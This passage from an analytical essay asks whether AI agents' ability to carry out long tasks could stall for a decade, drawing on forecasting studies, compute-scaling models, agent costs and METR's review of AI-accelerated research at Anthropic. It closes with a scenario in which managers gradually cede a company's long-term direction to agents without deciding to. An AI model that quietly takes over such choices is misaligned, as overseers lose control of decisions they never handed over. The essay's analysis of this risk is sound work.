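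Barak and Edelman expect skill to matter less over longer spans. The nuclear forecasts showed the opposite, with experts matching the simple rules at five years and doing far better than them at 25. But hardly any country changed its nuclear status within five years, so experts had little chance to outperform the rules over that span.

These results rest on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The significance tests count each country at each time span as a separate case, which makes the results look firmer than they are. The comparison could also easily have favored the non-experts, because the experts thought nuclear war less likely. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse on that question, 0.85 against 0.73 for non-experts. But forecasters spent only about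 a minute on each country, so they might have done better with more careful work.

Slow subjects outside politics can be more predictable still. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the real number was about 6.1 billion. By contrast, Tetlock's earlier research found that experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators within five years. The harbor depends on both population and policy, and its planners can predict how many people will live nearby in thirty years much better than they can predict what the government will tax.

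### How big projects turn out

Long plans also have to be carried out, and people have a worse record at that than at forecasting slow change. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford academic who studies very large projects, has compiled the outcomes of more than 16,000 of them. According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), only 8.5% met their estimates of both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Dan Gardner, a journalist who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half came in on budget.

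About one in 17 of the projects that kept to both budget and schedule also delivered the expected benefits. Predicting benefits requires more foresight than any other part of the plan, because they depend on how many people will use a railway or a port years later.

However, the figures don't measure foresight alone. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) attributes them to both the planning fallacy, which is honest overoptimism, and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately misstate the numbers to get approval. Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2014) adds that the projects that look best on paper are often those whose promoters have underestimated the costs most, so governments tend to build the worst ones, a pattern he calls "survival of the unfittest".

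One remedy is reference-class forecasting, in which planners start from what similar projects actually cost rather than from the details of their own project. An agent could do this for every proposed harbor in an afternoon. This would improve the estimates without requiring the agent to predict any further ahead. But it wouldn't prevent misrepresentation, because a promoter who wants a flattering estimate can ask an agent for one.

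This record also sets a fairly low standard for agents. In a ceiling regime, agents fail at long projects that people sometimes carry through. If carrying a project through means meeting all three promises, people manage it about once in 200 attempts. A more sensible test is whether the project gets built and proves worth having. Britain's HS2 railway may eventually pass that test, although its estimated cost has doubled and it won't carry passengers until the 2030s.

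### AI forecasters over a few months

Agents' forecasting has improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots scored below professional forecasters in Metaculus's tournaments in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one quarter the gap could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that humans were still ahead and projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. Then, on September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

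The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. This doesn't show that they are equally good, and the institute says its evidence supports parity better than superiority. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used extrapolation to adjust for the different questions.

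Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had been shown. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten the market price they were given, and that the superforecasters hadn't either.

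Copying market prices can't explain everything, since nobody makes money on a market by agreeing with its price. A developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, although we are more likely to hear about such traders than about those who lost. The objection matters more for long plans, because there is no market in a port's traffic in 2076 and a system that relies on prices would have none to use.

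The questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within about four months, and no AI system has a forecasting record spanning years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over those longer periods, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. Agents readily produce long-range forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch spent five minutes on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, with sensible reasons such as the 200 or more viruses that cause colds, but we won't know how good that forecast was for another 14 years.

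Success over months may not carry over to decades. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a forecaster who learns from short-term questions that things change more slowly than expected. Assuming this helps win forecasting tournaments, but it may be wrong over decades, when slow changes add up. AI progress may be an example, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year.

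Developers would need a model trained only on old texts for practice on historical records, and such a model could also supply the missing test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one, trained only on texts from before that year and tested on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The model assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, as expected if no later knowledge had leaked into its training. This shows that the cutoff works, but not whether the model can forecast. A small model trained on the limited text that survives may also be a poor guide to what a strong one could do.

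Planners also need a different kind of forecast from the ones in tournaments. They have to know what will happen if they build in one place rather than another. Astral Codex Ten says that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, ports with new breakwaters may attract more ships only because officials build breakwaters where they already expect more ships. The Forecasting Research Institute is using a strategy game, Freeciv, to measure whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation. Unlike port authorities, researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision, and play on to see what difference it makes.

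### Planning with little foresight

A planner doesn't need to know the future in order to do well in it. Suppose a port authority thinks it equally likely that traffic will stay flat or double. A small port costs $100 million and earns $150 million either way. A large port costs $200 million and earns $300 million if traffic doubles, but only $150 million if it doesn't. The authority could also build the small port, spend $10 million on spare land, and enlarge the port for another $100 million if traffic grows. Leaving out interest and the time that building takes, the profits in millions are:

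| Plan | Traffic stays flat | Traffic doubles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small port | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Large port | −50 | 100 | 25 |
| Small port with spare land | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Small or large, chosen by a perfect forecast | 50 | 100 | 75 |

A perfect forecast is worth $25 million to an authority that must build once and can't change its plan later. An authority with spare land gets $15 million of that without a forecast, though it still has to realize that traffic might grow.

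Correcting course works in a similar way. If errors in a plan double every two years, an error at the start is about 33,000 times larger after thirty years. If somebody reviews the plan every year and removes any errors, no error grows by more than 41% between reviews. The reviewer has to notice the error and be able to correct it. Money in reserve, spare land and good relations with the neighbors make correction easier in nearly any future, so a planner can start building these up long before knowing what they will be for.

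Limits on prediction restrict planning less than they restrict forecasting. They restrict it most when a choice is final and its result depends on something chaotic. A port, for example, can't be moved, and its success depends on trade. But engineers can study the currents and rivers that determine whether a bay will fill with silt before they build, and these change slowly.

Some long projects hardly depend on the outside world. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay gives the example of Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Nobody could be sure it would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof about twenty years later. Hamilton's plan could have failed for mathematical reasons, but not because of an election or a change in shipping. The unpredictability of the world is therefore no reason to think agents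 couldn't pursue research programs of that length.

### Why wealth may not behave like weather

Another reader, Vanessa, disputes the comparison with weather itself. She argues that chaos makes the starting point irrelevant only in systems that stay within fixed bounds. The atmosphere can only get so hot or so windy, so after a few weeks any two starting points lead to the same spread of possible weather, and knowing the starting point no longer helps a forecaster. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on the scales that matter to us, and they have grown for a long time without settling into a steady state. She says there must be some final limit, but humanity is far from it, which leaves plenty of room for an AI to plan better than people over long periods.

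Compound growth is an example of what she means. If two planners start with the same amount, and one's investments grow by 5% a year while the other's grow by 6%, the second planner has 33% more after thirty years and 61% more after fifty. The gap keeps widening, unlike a small lead in weather forecasting, which disappears within weeks.

Barak replied that such a system has two parts, a trend and chaotic behavior that amounts to noise over long periods. The trend keeps moving, but a simple rule describes it about as well as anything can. Complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so he expects the simple part to decide most of the result. In the example, anybody can learn to save and reinvest, and a machine that does the same has no advantage over them.

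Vanessa found this suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. She argued that processes run on many timescales at once and that the slow ones set the conditions for the fast ones, so a planner can begin with what changes slowly and work down to the details. People planning a harbor, for example, would start with the coastline and the population, then choose a site and a layout, and put off decisions about next year's cranes until then.

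In the example of the two investors, I think the disagreement depends on the source of the extra 1%. If it comes from a rule that people can copy, the lead disappears as soon as they copy it. But the lead can last if it comes from thousands of slightly better decisions about which engineer to hire or which machine to replace, because no simple rule captures them. Those decisions take good judgment over short spans, repeated for decades, rather than exceptional foresight. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will have an advantage over short spans, so my argument weakens their conclusion more than the argument about bounds does. My argument assumes that somebody lets the agent make those decisions.

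### Who loses when nobody can see ahead

An unpredictable world would leave long-range planning to people only if people could foresee things that agents couldn't. Tetlock's nuclear experts show that, in some subjects, some people can forecast better than others even 25 years ahead. If agents lacked that kind of knowledge, people would keep an advantage there. But the cause would be what agents had failed to learn, and the scarcity of training data from decades-long plans, rather than unpredictability, since the experts could forecast well enough in the same world.

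People may also know things about the future because they decide it. A minister who intends to build a railway to the port can forecast the port's traffic better than any outsider. That advantage would pass to anyone who replaced her, and an agent she told about her plans would share it.

Unpredictability reduces the value of a detailed long plan, whoever writes it. The sensible response is to commit to less at the start and revise more often, so the price of each revision matters. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At the lower price, a port authority that could afford only one serious review every five years could run one every day.

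## Whether limited computing power could cause a plateau

Agents gained most of their current abilities, including making cheap forecasts, after years of fast-growing spending on chips. If that spending lengthened their time horizons, horizons will grow more slowly once companies can't increase spending as fast. The slowdown could come at any task length, and it would have to be severe to cause a ten-year plateau.

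### From chips to time horizons

The most explicit model of the link comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In it, the horizon $Y$ depends on the computing used for training, $C$, multiplied by $A$, which stands for how much the developer's algorithms get out of each unit of computing:

$$Y = F(AC).$$

Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing of their own, $E$:

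$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

A higher $\beta$ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a higher $\lambda$ means that extra experiments help more. If $E$ grows steadily, $A$ ends up growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times the same rate. Extra computing therefore lengthens horizons in two ways, through larger training runs and through the better algorithms that larger experiments turn up. When both uses of computing grow at the rate $g_C$, the horizon grows at the rate

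$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training computing. Whitfill and his co-authors put $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, so horizons should grow about 0.9 times as fast as computing. That roughly matches OpenAI's history from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate.

In this model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of time horizons. If researchers' labor also matters, the growth of horizons falls by about 45% instead. But the model assumes that computing power, not labor, limits algorithmic progress, so it leaves out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

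Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing small and large language models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same algorithms, so differences in horizon within a family should come from computing power. A straight line on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation in horizon, or 95% after a correction for how much text each model had trained on for its size. The gains flattened slightly among the largest models. The researchers acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

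They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which computing growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than if the trend continued. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer.

These dates are outdated because the calculation starts from the old seven-month doubling time. It puts a one-week horizon at roughly 2028 even without a slowdown, but GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached one in September 2026. The predicted effect of slower computing growth is still untested. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect. They thought limits on computing would slow the growth of horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. In Whitfill's model, algorithms can make up less of it, because research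 on them needs chips too.

### The ten-year test

Agents' task length would have to double about 6.3 times to go from a quarter of a work year to twenty work years. For that to take ten years, each doubling would have to take 19 months on average, nearly five times as long as the recent four months. If the present pace halved, to one doubling every eight months, agents would get there in about four years.

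The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues implies that time horizons would double about every 19 months. In it, slower computing growth delays the one-week horizon by two years and the one-month horizon by four. Going from a week to a month takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. The additional two years of delay bring that to a little over three years, or about 19 months per doubling. The published delays are rounded, so the true doubling time could be anywhere from about one to two years. Still, a slowdown in computing growth no worse than the one in OpenAI's forecasts could be enough for a ten-year plateau if horizons kept their old relation to computing.

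Since 2024, horizons have grown faster than that relation predicts, unless computing growth also sped up. The table shows how long agents would take to progress from tasks of a quarter of a work year to tasks of twenty work years at different rates of computing growth. The middle column uses the old relation, in which horizons double every seven months when computing grows 3.3-fold a year. The last column assumes they double every four months with the same computing growth.

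| Computing for research and training, each year | Old relation | Recent relation |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.3-fold | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| Doubles | 6.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Grows by 55% | 10 years | 5.7 years |
| Grows by 30% | 17 years | 9.5 years |

If chips deliver 30% more computing per dollar every year, the last row corresponds to flat spending, and 55% growth in computing corresponds to spending that rises by about 19% a year. So under the old relation, a plateau requires spending on research and training to grow by no more than about 19% a year for a decade, but under the recent relation, even flat spending would not quite produce one. A shortage of electricity or chip factories would have the same effect as a shortage of money, because the model depends only on how fast computing grows.

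Keeping up the present pace of 3.3-fold growth a year with the same chips would require spending to rise about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a company spent $20 billion a year on research and training when its agents reached quarter-long tasks. By the time they reached tasks of twenty work years, it would be spending about $140 billion a year under the recent relation, or about $600 billion under the old one. Investors could well refuse to pay the larger sum, but a pause of two or three years would only delay longer tasks, so a plateau would require them to refuse for much longer.

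### Whether the fast pace was a one-time gain

Which column applies depends on why horizons began growing faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, including METR's horizons, and links the acceleration to reasoning models. Developers train these models with much more reinforcement learning than earlier ones. Because they started from the low level that Ord described, this increase took little computing power at first.

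Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses 10. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. The next tenfold increase raises it to 1,100, five and a half times as much, and the one after that raises it to 10,100. The first one or two tenfold increases therefore require a relatively modest increase in total computing power, but each later one multiplies the total by almost ten.

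In February 2026, some forecasters concluded from this that the fast trend was temporary. They expected growth to start slowing that year and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. So far, METR's chart doesn't show this. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the post-2024 trend at 50% success and about on it at 80%. In November, Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This evidence counts against a slowdown early in 2026, but not against one in 2027.

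A stronger claim from the same month has fared worse. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and puts its midpoint, where growth is fastest, at June 6, 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice the height of its midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a horizon of about three hours, so a curve passing near it would level off at around six hours. But Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. The paper says it is "not clear that progress will plateau". METR avoids such fits because small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling when growth has not yet slowed.

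Toby Ord expects the slowdown to come later, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*. He thought reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much computing power as pre-training, and another tenfold after that. More computing power was also on its way. And because METR's chart doesn't account for cost, companies could keep it rising by spending more on each task, even if that made the agents less practical to use. Ord declined to give a single figure for the slowdown but suggested that scaling might become "maybe half as big a deal". Even half the present pace would be far too fast to count as a ten-year plateau.

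In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI questioned whether reinforcement learning has to stay so inefficient. OpenAI had little reason to make it more efficient while it was a small part of training costs. In one comparison, a newer training method gained more than twice as much as GRPO, a common older method, from the same increase in computing. That comparison was run at a much smaller scale than the training of OpenAI's reasoning models. Such improvements would make the one-time expansion last longer, but nobody outside the companies knows how much longer.

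Analysts disagree about why the pace of improvement at Anthropic nearly doubled after October 2025. Infobae reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing was not the cause, and that METR attributes most of the change to the use of AI in research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the old relation between inputs and progress may still hold, and a spending slowdown would slow progress more than it would if METR is right.

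Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it.

### Chips for training and chips for running agents

Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has no confidence in that conclusion. The conclusion also covers only a year, much less than the decade that a ceiling regime requires.

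Chips have to run agents as well as train them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, running the strongest models. Even 33 million agents, working around the clock at human speed, would work as many hours as 145 million full-time workers. So there should be enough chips to attempt many long projects.

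Demand may still outgrow them. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI considers a shortage likely soon if present trends continue, especially for agents that work with very long texts, and expects it to raise the price of the strongest models. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents, measured at list prices, rose 62% between September and October. If it kept growing at that rate for a year, it would go from $2,400 a day to about $780,000, so growth will have to slow. Meanwhile, chips that run agents for researchers or customers are unavailable for training. But paying customers also give companies money to buy more chips.

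### What a long run costs

An agent might be able to do three months of work and still cost more than the person it would replace. Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025, using a METR chart of how agents' horizons grow with spending per task. He divided the cost of a run by the task length to get an hourly rate he could compare with a human wage.

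| | Rate on cheaper tasks | Rate on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13, where its gains level off |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350, on tasks of an hour and a half |
| Human software engineer | $120 an hour | about the same |

People cost about the same per hour on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task, while agents become much more expensive near the limit of their ability. Agents also fail half the time near that limit, so a buyer pays for about two attempts per success. Ord compared METR's record horizons to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible rather than practical. He found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as horizons grew. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates and could be several times too high.

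The Bun port suggests that long tasks needn't be expensive. It cost $27.50 per hour of task length, less than a quarter of the human wage Ord uses, even though the task was thousands of times longer than GPT-5's two hours. The port used newer models, and the work was easy to divide, so no agent had to work near the limit of its ability for long.

Agents look less competitive on research that is hard to divide. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which agents give better value for money than people. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from a record that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300, which pays for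 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. Three months of human work would cost $75,000 at that wage. METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

### Able to do it, but not worth paying for

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that reaching a fixed benchmark score had become much cheaper each year, even though much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

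At that pace, an agent that first does three months' work at ten times the human price would match the human price after about 17 months. To remain too expensive for ten years, it would have to start at about ten million times the human price. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, since very small models may never make good agents and cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. If the cost fell by only a third each year, an agent that started at 58 times the human price would remain too expensive for ten years. Cost could therefore put a lasting limit on which tasks are worth paying agents to do, but only if it falls much more slowly than it does now.

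Unreliable agents face a harder economic limit. *Agent economics*, a rough calculation that its author later revised, combines running costs with Ord's half-life model. If an agent costs $c$ per hour of task length and has a horizon of $H$, the average cost of one success on a task of length $t$ is

$$c\,t\,2^{t/H}.$$

A person paid $w$ an hour costs $wt$, so the agent is cheaper only when

$$t < H\log_2\frac{w}{c}.$$

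An agent with a 500-hour horizon that costs $12 an hour is cheaper than a human paid $120 an hour on tasks of up to about 1,660 hours. Cutting the agent's price tenfold, to $1.20 an hour, only doubles that limit, as would doubling its horizon. Price cuts alone could therefore never make such an agent competitive on 40,000-hour tasks. The formula assumes that the agent starts over after each failure. With regular reviews, the agent repeats only the bad parts, and costs rise roughly in line with task length.

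Neither kind of cost explains why people would keep doing the planning themselves. Recommending a harbor site takes about 300 hours of human work. Even at o3's $350 an hour, an agent's run would cost $105,000, about 0.1% of the price of a $100 million port. A port authority that trusted the agent's judgment would pay that.

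## Whether a plateau would last

If agents reached three-month tasks and stopped there, every AI company would have a large, cheap research staff of agents. The most valuable job for that staff would be to remove whatever was holding agents back. The plateau would last only if this research failed, or if people chose not to build or use agents that plan further ahead.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

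The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development. In August, the company said it had not reached that point. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says it then invited METR to check this claim.

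Four METR researchers worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. Their list of what they saw, which thezvi quotes, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, staff numbers, and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests.

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's overall judgment, which also rests on evidence it can't publish, is that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

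METR rules out faster growth in computing as an explanation for the acceleration. It also doubts that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have kept the acceleration going for a year, though any of them could have started it. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

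Most of this help still comes from AI working as an assistant. One researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered casually and a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company. METR also saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

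METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. thezvi notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, so readers cannot check METR's tentative finding that none would stop progress within a year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

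A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic's public report in August had put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the public claim was only just true. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold.

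### What the critics dispute

Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Treating that jump separately leaves scores that show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. The reply is fair, but outsiders can't check it.

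Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, and METR acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small increase in their rate of progress. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's claim with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

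The economists Imas and Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, but Naam notes that they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their explanation and METR's may overlap, because a company that buys more agent time for its researchers is both spending more and using more AI. The difference still matters for a plateau, because if progress needs ever larger budgets, research by agents would slow when investors stopped paying for it, before it had overcome the barrier.

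Some critics question METR's independence because it can only study Anthropic with the company's cooperation. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, they give it free use of their models.

None of these objections brings the estimate below the old pace. Over ten years, Ord's 1.4 would give Anthropic 14 years of progress at the old rate, while METR's 1.9 would give it 19. The dispute matters a great deal to people who expect superintelligence next year, but it matters less for whether a barrier could hold for a decade. That depends more on what kind of progress is speeding up.

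### What ten times the labor can buy

A doubling of overall progress requires much more than a doubling of research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Like Whitfill and colleagues, she multiplies training computing by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up:

$$g = g_{\text{computing}} + g_{\text{algorithms}}.$$

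If computing and algorithms each supplied half of past growth, and computing keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so multiplying labor alone by $x$ multiplies the rate of discovery by $\sqrt{x}$. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Because the easiest ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, she estimates that about a tenfold uplift in labor is needed today, with a lot of uncertainty.

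Agents stuck at three-month tasks could still become cheaper and more numerous, so a company's supply of research labor could keep growing during a plateau. With ten times the labor, the same experiments and no change in how hard ideas are to find, research would go about 3.2 times as fast. A barrier would then last ten years only if human researchers alone would have needed about 32 years to remove it. If the labor grew a hundredfold, a barrier would last ten years only if humans alone would have needed a century.

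Those figures probably overstate what agents could do, because much of their labor would be better for testing ideas than for choosing them. The plateau would also weaken the feedback that Cotra fears, in which each model is better at research than the last and so speeds up work on the next. But Anthropic's acceleration began with agents limited to tasks much shorter than three months. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If agents at that level or below have doubled the pace, agents that could do 500-hour research tasks should help at least as much.

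### When the research has to wait

More labor doesn't make the world produce results sooner. Suppose removing a barrier takes $R$ years of research at the old pace, plus $W$ years of waiting for results. With $x$ times the labor, the total is

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{x}} + W.$$

The values below are invented, but they show how much depends on the wait. The last column assumes ten times the labor.

| Barrier | Research at the old pace | Waiting | Total with agents' help |
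|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes during long runs | 10 years | 3 months | 3.4 years |
| Work that an expert can judge within weeks | 10 years | 1 year | 4.2 years |
| Decisions judged after five years, in three rounds | 4 years | 15 years | 16.3 years |

Research would remove the first barrier well within ten years. It saves less than three years out of 19 for the barrier in the last row, even though that barrier needs the least research. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore good evidence against a lasting plateau caused by mistakes, but much weaker evidence against one caused by slow feedback. METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the measure may exaggerate the real improvement.

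Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) makes a similar point about science. Language models have mostly learned from knowledge that people had already collected. Further progress would slow down if it required them to run experiments in the world. The essay notes that no slowdown had appeared by November 2025, and that METR's trend had become steeper. But METR's software tasks require hardly any new observations of the world, so that trend is a poor way to detect such a slowdown.

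Results in economic policy are hard to check. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a University of Zurich project in which agents write papers on the effects of real policies. An AI checker examined 1,000 of these papers and found at least one severe error in 842. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so their error rates are only roughly comparable, but papers that usually contain severe errors would be a bad basis for a thirty-year plan.

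Researchers might get around the wait by making models learn as much from each case as people do. A developer can test such a learning method within a day by giving a model ten examples of an unfamiliar job and seeing how well it does the eleventh. Research on learning from few examples therefore belongs near the top of the table, even though its purpose is to help with decisions at the bottom. Rapid progress on checkable tasks could thus end a plateau caused by slow feedback.

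Research by agents would end a plateau only if skill carried over from one kind of work to another. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* discusses whether an intelligent system has learned a few general ways of learning or many particular skills, and expresses doubt that large gains in mathematics and coding would soon transform other work. If intelligence is mostly particular skills, developers would have to work on each profession separately and wait for results in each. If it is mostly general ways of learning, a few years of research by agents might be enough. Even then, a port authority would have no thirty-year record of the new method working on harbors.

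### Who would hand over strategy

Somebody also has to want agents to plan further ahead. The owners of a company gain from handing over a decision if

$$(q_a-q_h)\,V + D > L.$$

Here $q_a$ is the chance of success when an agent decides, $q_h$ is the chance when a person decides, and $V$ is the value of success. $D$ is the cost of waiting for people to decide, and $L$ is the extra cost of being held responsible for an agent's decision, through insurance, lawsuits and lost trust.

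Suppose a successful harbor is worth $100 million, three months of deliberation by officials would cost $1 million in lost traffic ($D$), and $L$ is $5 million. The agent would then have to be over four percentage points more likely than the officials to choose well. In a ceiling regime, it is less likely than they are to do so. For a shipping line that changes its prices every hour, $D$ is much larger, so the company may let an agent decide even if a person would choose slightly better prices.

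If owners could judge how well agents plan, competition would therefore do little to make them hand long-term planning to agents until agents were good at it. But owners may not be able to judge this. If an agent's thirty-year plan looks as convincing as the officials' plan and costs far less, a port that uses it will have better accounts for many years before anyone learns which plan was right. Investors who judge by those accounts would reward delegation even where agents planned badly.

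Cheap, fast labor from agents would add to the pressure by making teams choose projects more often. A team that does one quarter-long project after another chooses its next project four times a year, but if agents finish each project in five days, it has to choose 73 times a year. Its managers can let the agents sit idle while they decide, approve the agents' suggestions without much thought, or let the agents choose. No single project choice looks like strategy, but together these choices determine where the company will be in ten years. Managers who stop making them carefully could lose control of the company's long-term direction without ever deciding to hand it over.

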